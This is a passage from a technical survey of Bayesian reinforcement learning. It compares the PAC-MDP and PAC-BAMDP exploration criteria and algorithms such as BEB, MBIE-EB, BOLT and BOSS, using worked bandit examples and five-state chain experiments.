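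Ma and Lee still described full Bayesian planning as typically intractable in December 2025, and recent methods approximate the belief as well as the search. *VariBASed* (2026) combines a learned, approximate belief with sequential Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many futures in parallel, copies the promising ones and discards the rest. This extends belief-space planning to problems where a table of counts would be useless, such as those with continuous states. But more simulation can't correct a wrong belief, so the method lacks BAMCP's convergence guarantee. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies the BAMDP to agents that have learned a model from a fixed dataset. Such an agent is uncertain about everything the data doesn't cover, and it updates its belief about the environment as it acts. The experiments use simulated robots that run or hop.

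## Why can a Bayes-optimal agent settle on the wrong action for good?

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy exactly can end up repeating an inferior action forever. Once it stops trying the better action, its belief about that action stays the same, so it keeps making the same decision.

### One failure is enough

The four-pull example had two arms, a known one that pays 0.6 and an unknown one with a uniform prior. Suppose the run instead continues forever with γ = 0.9, and the unknown arm actually pays 1 with probability 0.9. The best policy is then to play the unknown arm on every step.

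The agent begins by trying the unknown arm. Playing the known arm forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while trying the unknown arm once and staying with it only if it gives a reward is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (1/2 × 6.67 + 1/2 × 6) = 6.2.

With probability 0.1, this first pull fails. The arm's expected reward then drops to 1/3, so pulling it again would give up 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 in expected immediate reward. Even if one more pull revealed the arm's true probability exactly, the agent would gain only if that probability were above 0.6. After one failure, the agent considers this 16 percent likely, and the expected gain is 0.4³/3, or about 0.021 per later pull. All later pulls together have a discounted weight of 9, so the information would add at most 0.19, which is less than the 0.267 given up. A real pull reveals much less, so any plan that tries the arm again is worse than playing the known arm.

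The agent therefore plays the known arm and learns nothing about the other one. On the next step it faces the same comparison with the same belief, so it never tries the other arm again.

*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) lists Gittins indices as total discounted rewards. Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a reward per pull. For γ = 0.9, the results match Weber's values of 0.703 for an untried arm, which is above the known arm's 0.6, and 0.500 after one failure, which is below it. The table also shows that the agent gives up after a success followed by two failures, when the index is 0.516. Including this case raises the probability of giving up for good to at least 0.109, and the other stopping points among the table's smallest counts bring it to about 0.115.

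In those runs, the optimal value is 9 and the agent's value is 6. For any ε below 3, every remaining step is therefore a poor step, so the agent takes infinitely many of them. With δ = 0.05, a PAC-MDP agent would need a bound on the number of poor steps that holds with probability at least 0.95. No finite bound does so here, so the Bayes-optimal agent is not PAC-MDP.

A designer can't fix this by choosing a smaller δ, because the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't use δ. The prior and γ determine which results make the agent give up, and the environment determines how likely those results are. R-MAX can also misjudge an arm and abandon it forever, but its designer can make this arbitrarily rare by increasing m, the number of tries. Of the three conditions in Strehl and colleagues' theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent violates optimism. It values its situation at 6 when the optimal value is 9, and its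 later actions never correct the error.

An agent can also settle on the worse arm when it knows neither arm's success probability in advance. Suppose it has a uniform prior for both arms, whose true success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If it tries the better arm first and fails, that arm's index stays at 0.500 while the agent plays the other arm. The other arm's index changes with each result and approaches 0.6 as the agent keeps playing it. With positive probability, this index never falls below 0.500, and the agent never returns to the better arm.

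### What it would cost to find out

By the Bayesian standard, the agent made no error. If 1,000 agents each have an unknown arm drawn from the uniform prior, the first pull fails for about 500 of them. Of these, about 80 have an arm that is better than the known one and 420 have a worse one, but no agent can tell which group it is in.

If all 500 agents pulled the unknown arm once more, they would give up a total of 133 in expected reward. Even if that pull revealed the arm's true value to each agent, the 80 for whom it is better would later gain a total of only 96, after discounting. The policy with the highest average return therefore leaves these 80 on the wrong arm forever, a fifth of the 400 agents whose unknown arm is better.

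The PAC-MDP criterion applies separately to the agent's performance on each possible arm. If the arm gives a reward with probability 0.9, the agent gives up on it for good about 11 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.65, the agent gives up on it for good at least 43 percent of the time, although it then loses only 0.05 in expected reward per pull.

### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists studied this problem decades before Kakade defined the sample complexity of exploration. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that with a finite set of prices, a seller who follows the optimal policy is generally not certain to learn the truth eventually. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete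 Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit him with the name "incomplete learning" for this outcome, in which the seller has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed for a general class of bandit problems that discounting leads the Gittins index policy to incomplete learning.

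Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that this problem can persist even when the seller can choose any price, although a small change of price costs little and still provides some information. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one demand model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so the customer's decision gives no evidence about which model is true. If the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer only, it charges 1. Its belief never changes, so it keeps charging 1 and earns an average of 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.544 under the first model and 0.533 under the second.

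This seller ignores the value of information, but McLennan showed that, for some pairs of demand curves, even a Bayes-optimal seller who discounts the future can end up at the uninformative price. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) extend the result to problems with more than two candidate models, if the discount factor is small enough. In their model, the agent may keep experimenting without ever learning the truth. As its belief approaches the point where it would choose the uninformative action, it learns less from each action and its belief moves in smaller steps. When the belief moves away, learning speeds up again. A move towards that point therefore has a stronger effect than an equal move away from it, and this "stochastic ratchet effect" can draw the belief to that point.

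Incomplete learning isn't inevitable. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that an optimal agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis) studies a problem in which every arm's expected reward depends on the same unknown number, so each pull of any arm provides information about all of them. The paper proves that the optimal discounted policy then settles on the best arm with probability one. If the problem also includes an arm whose expected reward is known and doesn't depend on that number, the agent may again settle on the wrong arm for good, because it can then have an attractive action that reveals nothing about the alternatives.

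### Bonuses that shrink too fast

Kolter and Ng's algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), plans with the mean MDP and adds β/(1 + n) to the reward of each state-action pair, where β is a constant and n includes the prior's counts. MBIE-EB, which is PAC-MDP, uses a bonus of β/√n. Kolter and Ng prove in their Theorem 2 that an algorithm can't be PAC-MDP if its bonus never exceeds β/nᵖ for some constants β and p > 1/2. For any such bonus, there is an MDP in which the algorithm has a probability above 0.15 of staying more than some fixed amount ε₀ below the optimum for an unlimited number of steps.

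The MDP in the proof is a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 3/4, but the algorithm doesn't know this probability. The other pays a known 3/4 − ε₀. The algorithm adds the bonus only to its estimate for the first arm, then plays the arm with the higher value.

After n pulls, the average payment from the unknown arm typically differs from 3/4 by about 0.43/√n. A bonus of β/nᵖ shrinks faster than this, so it eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary bad luck. The proof uses the probability that the average falls short of 3/4 by at least 2β/nᵖ, twice the largest possible bonus. When this happens, the estimate is still at least β/nᵖ too low even with the bonus added.

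Most PAC proofs use inequalities that show large errors to be rare. This one needs the opposite, and Slud's inequality provides it. The inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of such a shortfall:

1 − Φ( 8β / (√3 · n^(p−1/2)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Because p is above 1/2, the fraction shrinks as n grows. It reaches 1 when n = (8β/√3)^(2/(2p−1)), and 1 − Φ(1) is about 0.159.

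With β = 1 and p = 1, this threshold is 64/3, or about 21 pulls, and ε₀ is 3/64, or about 0.047. A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. In 16 percent of runs, the arm pays at most 14 times in its first 22 pulls. The algorithm's estimate is then at most 0.636, or 0.682 with the bonus of 1/22. A known arm that pays 0.70 looks better, so the algorithm switches to it for good, if it hasn't already done so.

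A bonus of β/√n avoids this because it shrinks at the same rate as the typical error. The designer can then choose β large enough to cover all but the most unlikely errors, which is why β depends on δ in an algorithm like MBIE-EB.

After stating the theorem, Kolter and Ng add that "Bayesian exploration itself" isn't PAC-MDP either. Their proof doesn't show this, because it covers algorithms that add a bonus to an estimate, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent plans by accounting for how its beliefs will change. Proving the claim therefore requires the direct argument from the two arms.

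However, the remark does fit the Gittins indices. In a bandit problem, one can treat the difference between an arm's index and its expected reward as the Bayes-optimal agent's bonus. The table below uses Katehakis and Derman's values for γ = 0.9 and arms with equal numbers of successes and failures. These counts include one success and one failure from the prior.

| Successes + failures | Index | Implied bonus | Typical error of the estimate |
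|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.537 | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.520 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.508 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.504 | 0.004 | 0.035 |

The bonus falls by about half each time the number of observations doubles, so it shrinks roughly as 1/n, like BEB's. After 200 observations, it covers only about an eighth of the typical error.

Kolter and Ng play down the practical importance of their theorem, calling the setting "fairly extreme" and noting that it implies only a small loss even in the worst case. The loss is small in their example, about 0.05 per pull. In the example with one failure, the agent loses 0.3 per pull, a third of what it could earn.

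### When the conflict shrinks

An agent with a higher discount factor can tolerate more initial failures before it abandons the uncertain arm. If the known arm still yields 0.6, the bound on the value of information limits how many failures the agent could tolerate at each discount factor. After k failures and no successes, perfect information would add 0.4^(k+2)/(k+2) per later pull, and another try lowers expected immediate reward by 0.6 − 1/(k+2).

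| γ | Effective horizon | Initial failures that certainly make the agent give up | Probability if the arm pays 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.00001 |

These probabilities are lower bounds, because the agent may also give up earlier or after a mixed series of results. Impatient agents do much worse. At γ = 0.5, the index of an untried arm is only 0.559, so the agent never tries it and plays the wrong arm in every run. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead would also never try the unknown arm if its horizon were three pulls.

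*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves a more general result for arms with normally distributed rewards. As γ approaches 1, an arm's Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's mean. At γ = 0.99, this quantile would be the value that the agent thinks the mean has a 1 percent chance of exceeding, about 2.3 standard deviations above its estimate. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, so a very patient Bayesian agent explores much like one with a PAC-MDP bonus. The faster decline at γ = 0.9 appears once the agent has many more observations than the effective horizon.

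The conflict remains for any fixed γ below 1. A single failure lowers the index of an arm with a uniform prior, so there is always a reward for the known arm that makes the agent give up on the unknown arm after one failure. This happens for any reward between 0.500 and 0.703 at γ = 0.9, and between 0.426 and 0.621 at γ = 0.75. A higher γ moves the range up, which leaves less room for the unknown arm to be better.

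An informative prior can help more. Suppose the agent starts with counts of 10 successes and 1 failure. At γ = 0.9, one failed pull lowers the index only from 0.934 to 0.869, and the agent needs at least five failures in a row before it prefers an alternative with a known payoff of 0.6. But if it starts with 1 success and 10 failures, the index is 0.127, so the agent never tries the arm.

The conflict can also disappear if the prior contains only environments that the agent can identify quickly. In the earlier example with two slot machines, a single pull identified the environment, so the Bayes-optimal agent made at most one poor step. That bound holds only for the two environments in the prior.

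### Why a PAC-MDP agent is not Bayes-optimal

If δ is below 0.1, a PAC-MDP agent must sometimes try the unknown arm again after one failure. Otherwise, its probability of failing would exceed δ when the arm gives a reward 90 percent of the time. But under the uniform prior with γ = 0.9, trying the arm again after a single failure always lowers the expected discounted reward. So no agent can satisfy both criteria exactly in this problem.

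Exploring more can greatly reduce expected return. An agent that plays the unknown arm 100 times before comparing the two has an expected return of about 5.0 under the prior, while the Bayes-optimal agent earns at least 6.2 and an agent that never explores earns 6. A hundred tries isn't especially cautious, since the estimate will still typically be off by up to 0.05. Kawaguchi describes the same problem in larger MDPs, complaining that PAC-MDP agents earn little reward for a long time.

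However, the PAC-MDP criterion doesn't require the agent to explore early. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent could follow the Bayes-optimal policy for its first 200 steps and then switch to R-MAX. This adds at most 200 poor steps, so the agent is still PAC-MDP for this γ. All rewards after step 200 contribute less than 0.00000001 in total to the return from the first step, so the agent is also almost exactly Bayes-optimal when judged from that step. But from step 201 onwards, it explores in ways that lower its expected return under the belief it holds at the time. Detecting this requires comparing the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy at every step, using its belief at that step.

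## How much greedier can an agent be if it is judged against the Bayes-optimal policy?

Kolter and Ng kept Kakade's method of counting poor steps but required the agent to come close to the Bayes-optimal policy for its belief at each step, instead of the optimal policy for the true MDP. An agent can meet this standard with an exploration bonus that shrinks much faster than a PAC-MDP agent's. How much this reduces exploration also depends on the size of the bonus, which is very different in the proofs and in the experiments.

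### The PAC-BAMDP criterion

Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, named the criterion PAC-BAMDP and gave it a general definition. Let V^π(s, b) be the value of a policy π from state s, averaged over the MDPs in the belief b, and let V∗(s, b) be the highest such value. A learning algorithm L is PAC-BAMDP if, with probability at least 1−δ,

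V^L(sₜ, bₜ) ≥ V∗(sₜ, bₜ) − ε

on all but a polynomial number of steps.

The Bayes-optimal agent takes no poor steps under the PAC-BAMDP criterion, because it always does as well as its belief allows. This holds even in the earlier example, where after one failure the agent abandoned an arm that pays 90 percent of the time, and every later step counted as poor under the PAC-MDP criterion.

Araya-López and colleagues point out that PAC-MDP needs a tolerance because the agent lacks data, whereas PAC-BAMDP needs one only because the agent lacks computing time. A PAC-BAMDP agent takes poor steps because it plans approximately, and with unlimited computing power it would take none. Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound on poor steps therefore has no counterpart for PAC-BAMDP.

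### Two nearly identical algorithms

Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus) is PAC-MDP. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from observed averages, adds a bonus to each reward and solves the resulting MDP:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states, the maximum is over actions a′, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s.

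Kolter and Ng's BEB does almost the same with the mean MDP:

V_H(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) · V_(H−1)(s′, b) ]

Here n(s, a) is the α₀(s, a) of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Value iteration can solve this equation because the belief b stays fixed during planning. The bonus makes up for leaving learning out of the plan.

With β = 2.5 for both algorithms, the bonuses develop as follows:

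| n | MBIE-EB | BEB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |

MBIE-EB's bonus takes 62,500 visits to fall below 0.01. BEB's takes about 250.

### Where the two rates come from

MBIE-EB's bonus has to cover the error in an estimate. Each time the agent tries a pair, it observes a reward and a next state, which together are worth r + γV∗(s′). The average of these numbers over many tries approaches Q∗(s, a), the true value of the pair. Each number lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n of them is too low by β/√n or more:

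exp(−2β²(1−γ)²)

This expression doesn't contain n. A bonus that shrinks as 1/√n therefore gives the same protection after ten tries as after ten thousand. Strehl and Littman use

β = (1/(1−γ)) · √( ln(2SAm/δ)/2 )

where m is the number of tries after which the algorithm ignores further data about a pair. This makes the probability of an underestimate at most δ/(2SAm) for each pair and each number of tries, and at most δ/2 for all of them together.

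BEB's bonus has to cover a smaller quantity, the most the agent could gain by updating its beliefs within its horizon. Suppose a state-action pair has a total count of n and the agent observes one more transition from it, to state j. The probability of j rises by (n − α_j)/(n(n + 1)), where α_j is the old count for j. The other probabilities fall by the same total amount, so the absolute changes sum to at most 2/(1 + n).

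In H steps the agent can add at most H observations, so the probabilities shift by at most 2H/(1 + n). No next state is worth more than H, so learning about this pair can increase the value of taking it by at most 2H²/(1 + n), which is BEB's bonus with β = 2H². Kolter and Ng prove that with this β, BEB never values a state below its Bayes-optimal value.

For example, suppose an action has led to a good state 50 times and to a bad one 50 times. The estimated probability of 0.5 is typically off by about 0.05, but six more observations, even if all are good, raise it only to 56/106, or 0.528. After 10,000 observations, the typical error is 0.005, and six more good ones raise the estimate by only 0.0003. The estimate may still be wrong by more than the agent could discover in six steps, and a Bayes-optimal agent with a horizon of six has no reason to give up reward to find out.

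The earlier two-armed problem shows how much each rule explores. One arm pays a known 0.6, and the agent has a uniform prior for the other, which in fact pays half the time. If the agent always plans three pulls ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the unknown arm. BEB with H = 3 has β = 18 and keeps trying it until the bonus drops below 0.1. The calculation below assumes that the estimate stays at 0.5 and that only the unknown arm receives a bonus. For MBIE-EB, it uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and values of at most 3, which give a β of about 7.8.

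| | Tries with the β from the proof | Tries with β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, three pulls ahead | 0 | 0 |
| BEB | about 180 | about 20 |
| MBIE-EB | about 6,000 | about 600 |

BEB explores far less than MBIE-EB here, but it still gives exploration much more weight than the Bayes-optimal policy it is supposed to approximate. With three pulls left, the information from trying the unknown arm once is worth 0.083 to a Bayes-optimal agent, while BEB's first bonus for that try is 6.

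### What BEB's theorem guarantees

Kolter and Ng's Theorem 1 covers BEB with β = 2H² and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent must also stop updating its belief about a pair once the pair's count exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1−δ, BEB is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

O( (SAH⁶/ε²) · log(SA/δ) )

steps.

The proof follows the pattern of the PAC-MDP proofs. A state-action pair becomes known once its count reaches 4H³/ε. Its bonus is then at most ε/(2H), so over H steps the bonuses for known pairs add at most ε/2 to the value. For unknown pairs, the proof caps the bonus at H. If the agent reaches an unknown pair within H steps with probability at most ε/(2H²), these pairs add at most another ε/2. BEB's estimates are never below the Bayes-optimal values, so an agent that earns within ε of its estimate is also within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy.

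If the probability is higher, the agent will probably soon add to the count of some unknown pair, which it can do at most SA · 4H³/ε times. Each attempt to do so takes up to H steps, and about 2H²/ε attempts are enough for one success. Multiplying these three numbers gives the bound.

For five states, two actions, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, β is 72 and a state-action pair becomes known at a count of 8,640. The bound is 4.7 × 10⁷ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The PAC-MDP bound that Kolter and Ng used for comparison, S²AH⁶/ε³, is 2.3 × 10⁹, fifty times as large. Their own bound has one fewer factor of 1/ε because a bonus that shrinks as 1/n reaches a small value τ after about 1/τ visits, whereas an estimate needs about 1/τ² samples to become that accurate. It has one fewer factor of S because a change of belief is at most 2/(1 + n) for any number of next states.

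### Why the bounds don't compare

Kolter and Ng warn that the two kinds of bound are "not directly comparable". Fewer poor steps don't mean faster learning if the agent has an easier policy to match. With a confident enough prior, the bound becomes trivial. If a designer started every pair in the example above with a count of 10,000, every pair would be known before the first step, and BEB would follow the mean MDP of its prior forever. By the PAC-BAMDP count it would take no poor steps, even if the prior were completely wrong.

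BEB's numerical advantage has also disappeared since 2009. In 2010, Szita and Szepesvári's MoRmax achieved a PAC-MDP bound of order SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), which is the same as BEB's if H stands for the effective horizon. Ma and Lee's bound on the number of steps at which the agent's current policy is poor is much lower, and it compares the agent with the optimal policy for the true MDP. Much of the gap Kolter and Ng saw came from the proofs available at the time.

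The proof of Theorem 1 also has a weak point. It uses the probability of reaching an unknown pair under the agent's belief, but its counting argument depends on how often the agent actually reaches such a pair. The two agree on average if the true MDP was drawn from the prior. If the prior is wrong, an agent could keep expecting to reach an unknown pair and never reach one.

Araya-López and colleagues report finding errors in Kolter and Ng's proof, which they call "rectifiable" and had discussed with them. They don't say what the errors were, but an appendix contains a new analysis of BEB for discounted rewards in which the agent never stops updating its belief. Two things can now make BEB's value for a known pair too high. One is the bonus, β/(1 + n). The other is that the belief may shift during the next H steps, which can cost about as much again. The analysis therefore treats a pair as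 known once its count reaches 8β/(ε(1−γ)), and the bound becomes

SAH⁴/(ε²(1−γ)²), up to constants and logarithms.

H is now the number of steps the planner looks ahead, which must be large enough that later rewards add at most ε/2. If H is on the order of the effective horizon, the count again grows as the sixth power of that horizon. Each attempt to reach an unknown pair can take up to H steps. Kolter and Ng included these steps, but this count omits them, so a strict version would have another factor of H.

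With the constants restored, the version of BEB covered by the proof is hardly greedy. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the planner has to look 117 steps ahead, which makes β about 27,000, and a pair becomes known at a count of 44 million. R-MAX needed about 80 million tries per pair in the same example, with constants left out. MBIE-EB's β is only about 70 if δ = 0.05 and m is 80 million, so BEB's bonus starts out much larger than MBIE-EB's and stays larger for roughly the first 150,000 tries of each pair. Araya-López and colleagues note that a smaller β, 2H(1−γ^H)/(1−γ), or about 4,700 here, already guarantees optimism. Even with this β, BEB's bonus is larger than MBIE-EB's for the first 4,500 tries.

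### Optimism about transitions

BEB adds imagined reward even though the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions. Araya-López and colleagues considered it more natural to be optimistic about the transitions themselves. Their algorithm, BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions), chooses an action a together with a next state σ that it would like to reach. It then plans as if it had already seen a lead to σ another η times:

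P(s′) = ( α(s, a, s′) + η · [s′ = σ] ) / ( α₀(s, a) + η )

The bracket is 1 if s′ is the desired state and 0 otherwise. With counts of 50 and 50 and η = 6, BOLT gives the good state a probability of 56/106, or 0.528, as in the example above. Setting η = H thus covers the luckiest sequence of observations the agent could make within its planning horizon. Kawaguchi later used the same technique for his relaxed criterion, with far fewer imagined observations.

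Araya-López and colleagues prove that BOLT is PAC-BAMDP when η = H and the prior has an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. Their bound on the number of poor steps is of order SAH²/(ε²(1−γ)²), a factor of H² lower than their bound for BEB, though the proof omits the same factor of H. Each planning update takes S times as much computation as in BEB, unless the prior rules out most of the next states.

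An excessive η also does less harm than an excessive β. BOLT's probabilities cannot exceed 1 however large η is, so its value estimates never exceed what some MDP could provide. BEB's bonus grows with β without limit. With β = 27,000, an agent would value a single visit to a new state-action pair at more than a thousand times the largest return that any policy could earn.

### The five-state chain

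Researchers have mostly compared these algorithms in a small environment that Malcolm Strens introduced in 2000. It has five states in a row and two actions. Action a moves the agent forward one state. In the fifth state, it keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 1. Action b returns the agent to the first state and gives a reward of 0.2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and performs the other action instead.

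The best policy is to always choose a. The agent then spends 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of its time in the fifth state and earns about 0.368 per step, compared with about 0.160 if it always chooses b. A cautious learner may be drawn to b because b gives a reward immediately, while a gives none until the agent has moved forward four times in a row.

Kolter and Ng ran BEB and MBIE-EB 500 times each on the chain with H = 6. They tried a wide range of values for β and kept the best, which was 2.5 for both algorithms. BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB, as they had expected because its bonus shrinks faster. Theorem 1 requires β = 72, which was far too large because the bonus for a pair would stay above 1, the highest reward in the chain, until the pair's count reached 71. Their Theorem 2 shows that BEB can settle on an inferior policy in other environments, but this danger mattered little here. Kolter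 and Ng stress that the chain is too small for the experiment to be a rigorous evaluation.

*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) repeated the comparison with 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps. BEB and MBIE-EB again both did best with β = 2.5. BEB earned an average of 342.3 and MBIE-EB 336.5, while the optimal policy would earn about 367.7. With this many runs, the difference between the two algorithms is certainly real, but it is less than two percent of the total reward. In the worst tenth of runs, BEB earned at most 302.0 and MBIE-EB at most 298.6.

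Araya-López and colleagues used the chain to test how the algorithms respond to poorly chosen parameters. They also varied how much structure the prior contained. The table shows the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs.

| What the prior assumes | Mean MDP, no bonus | BEB, β = 1 | BEB, β = 150 | BOLT, η = 7 | BOLT, η = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared structure | 230 | 343 | 165 | 290 | 279 |
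| One slip probability per action | 355 | 363 | 298 | 367 | 358 |
| One shared slip probability | 366 | 366 | 367 | 368 | 367 |

If the agent knows that every transition has the same slip probability, it learns about the whole chain from every step, and the amount of deliberate exploration hardly matters. Without that knowledge, an agent with no bonus loses more than a third of the achievable reward. BEB with β = 150 does even worse, earning little more than an agent that always returns to the first state.

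BOLT's proof requires η to be roughly 150 when γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, and with that value BOLT earns only about 11 points less than with η = 7. BEB's proof would require a β of 45,000. So BOLT can keep its guarantee on the chain and still earn a reasonable reward, whereas BEB already fails with a bonus 300 times too small for its guarantee. BOLT is still sensitive to its parameter, though. Kawaguchi and Araya-López found that η = 1.4 was best on the unstructured chain, where BOLT earned 345.7, slightly more than BEB.

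A bonus can be harmful when the prior leaves little to discover. In a marble maze, Araya-López and colleagues gave the agent a prior that grouped the maze's positions into 16 types. An agent without a bonus scored −0.590 on average. BOLT reached −0.445 with its best parameter, but BEB's best score was −2.127. They also tested occasional random actions as an alternative to a bonus, but these did not improve on planning with the mean MDP alone in any of their problems.

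### What tuning gives up

Strehl and Littman, who invented MBIE-EB, also tuned its β on two test problems. In RiverSwim, a chain of six states, the agent has to swim against a current to reach the main reward. In SixArms, six gambles lead to rooms with different payoffs. The best values of β were 0.4 and 0.8 times the maximum reward, about a hundredth of what the proof requires for problems of this size. They also let the algorithm keep learning from all its data instead of only the first m tries. The β in the proof grows with the logarithm of m, so without a limit on m, no finite β satisfies the formula.

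MBIE-EB learned quickly in both environments. In SixArms it soon ruled out the poor gambles, while R-MAX and E3, depending on their parameters, either settled on an inferior policy or kept wasting tries. The advantage over R-MAX came from a bonus that shrinks gradually with each observation, and an agent can use such a bonus without having a PAC-MDP guarantee.

Kolter and Ng's experiment used β = 2.5 for both algorithms, with values of at most 6. At these settings, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that MBIE-EB has at most a 71 percent chance of underestimating a state-action pair's value after a given number of tries. BEB's β was about a thirtieth of the one in Theorem 1. Neither algorithm therefore had the guarantee that motivated its design, and the experiment simply compared a bonus of 2.5/√n for MBIE-EB with one of 2.5/(1 + n) for BEB, where n is the number of tries. It supports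 the claim that a faster-shrinking bonus can earn more reward, but it doesn't test whether judging agents by PAC-BAMDP instead of PAC-MDP produces better ones.

A designer can tune β like this only by running the agent in the test environment many times. Araya-López and colleagues object that an agent in a truly unknown environment can't be tuned this way, and that a good algorithm should work on different problems with the same parameters.

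### How much depends on the policy used for comparison

An agent can be greedier still if the policy it has to match explores even less. Kawaguchi and Araya-López weakened the standard in this way with POT (Probably Optimistic Transition), an algorithm that plans for only as many favourable observations as the agent is likely to make. If a transition has a probability of at most 0.01, for example, the agent is very unlikely to see it three or more times in the next five steps, so POT ignores futures in which it does. POT scored 347.5 on the chain, more than BEB or BOLT, and stayed above 300 over a wider range of parameters. Its guarantee compares it with a planner that ignores the same futures, and Kawaguchi and Araya-López left open how close that planner comes to the Bayes-optimal policy.

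*Bayesian optimistic Kullback–Leibler exploration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) kept the original standard but directed the exploration better. Its algorithm, BOKLE, plans with the most favourable transition probabilities within a certain distance of the belief's average. This distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ, and it shrinks as 1/n². After many observations, this has nearly the same effect as a bonus of order 1/n, like BEB's, but multiplied by the standard deviation of the next states' values. If an action can lead to two states of equal value, the agent has no reason to learn which is more likely, so BOKLE's bonus vanishes, while BEB would keep exploring that action.

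Lee and colleagues prove a bound of order SAH⁴/ε² on the number of poor steps BOKLE takes, the same as for BOLT when H stands for the effective horizon. But they treat the smallest non-zero transition probability in the true environment as a constant, and the bound grows as that probability shrinks. On the chain, with all rewards multiplied by ten, BOKLE averaged 3,471 over 50 runs, BEB 3,344 and BOLT 3,232. Each average has a standard error of around 40, so BOKLE's lead over BEB is only about two standard errors of the difference.

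In continuous environments, an agent never visits the same state twice, so visit counts are useless. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the value of a state, belief and action from nearby samples and adds a bonus that grows with the distance to them. The number of poor steps is polynomial in the number of samples needed to cover all the combinations of state, belief and action that the agent can reach. Unlike BEB, which learns about one MDP over a single run, Bayes-CPACE prepares a policy in advance for a finite list of possible MDPs, and the MDP may change after a reset.

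The BOKLE paper also considers whether an agent could explore less under another Bayesian criterion, Bayesian regret, and concludes that it probably could not. Bayesian regret is ordinary regret averaged over the prior, so the agent again has to compete with a policy that knows the true MDP. The Bayesian bandit algorithm Bayes-UCB needs as much exploration as its non-Bayesian counterpart, KL-UCB, and the regret proof for posterior sampling uses the same set of plausible MDPs as the proof for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm without a prior. In both cases, the uncertainty that the agent has to resolve shrinks as 1/√n.

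## Can an agent use a prior and still have a guarantee in the true environment?

There is a middle position between the PAC-MDP criterion and Bayesian optimality. Researchers who take it assume that the true MDP, M, is a random draw from the agent's prior b₀. They count poor steps as Kakade did, by comparing the agent with the optimal policy for M. But the probability in the guarantee covers the draw of M as well as the luck within a run:

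Pr[ number of poor steps ≤ bound ] ≥ 1 − δ, with M drawn from b₀

A PAC-MDP agent has to meet this condition in each MDP separately. Here an agent may fail in every run in some MDPs, as long as the total prior probability of those MDPs is at most δ. In return, the bound can depend on the prior, so useful prior knowledge can make it smaller.

The Bayes-optimal agent fails to meet even this weaker condition. In the earlier example with a known arm that pays 0.6, a uniform prior for the other arm and γ = 0.9, the agent gives up on the unknown arm after one failure. With ε = 0.1, every later step is then poor if the unknown arm pays more than 61 percent of the time. The probability that the arm is this good and its first pull fails is 0.39²/2, or 7.6 percent. If δ is 0.05, no finite bound can hold, so an agent has to explore more than is Bayes-optimal to meet the condition.

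### BOSS: combining several sampled models

Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use random draws from the belief to make an agent optimistic. Their algorithm, BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), works as follows:

1. Draw K complete MDPs from the current belief.
2. Merge them into one MDP with the same states but K × A actions. Each of these actions pairs a sampled model i with a real action j, and leads to the next states with the probabilities that model i gives for j.
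3. Solve the merged MDP and follow its optimal policy, taking the real action j whenever the policy chooses the pair (i, j).
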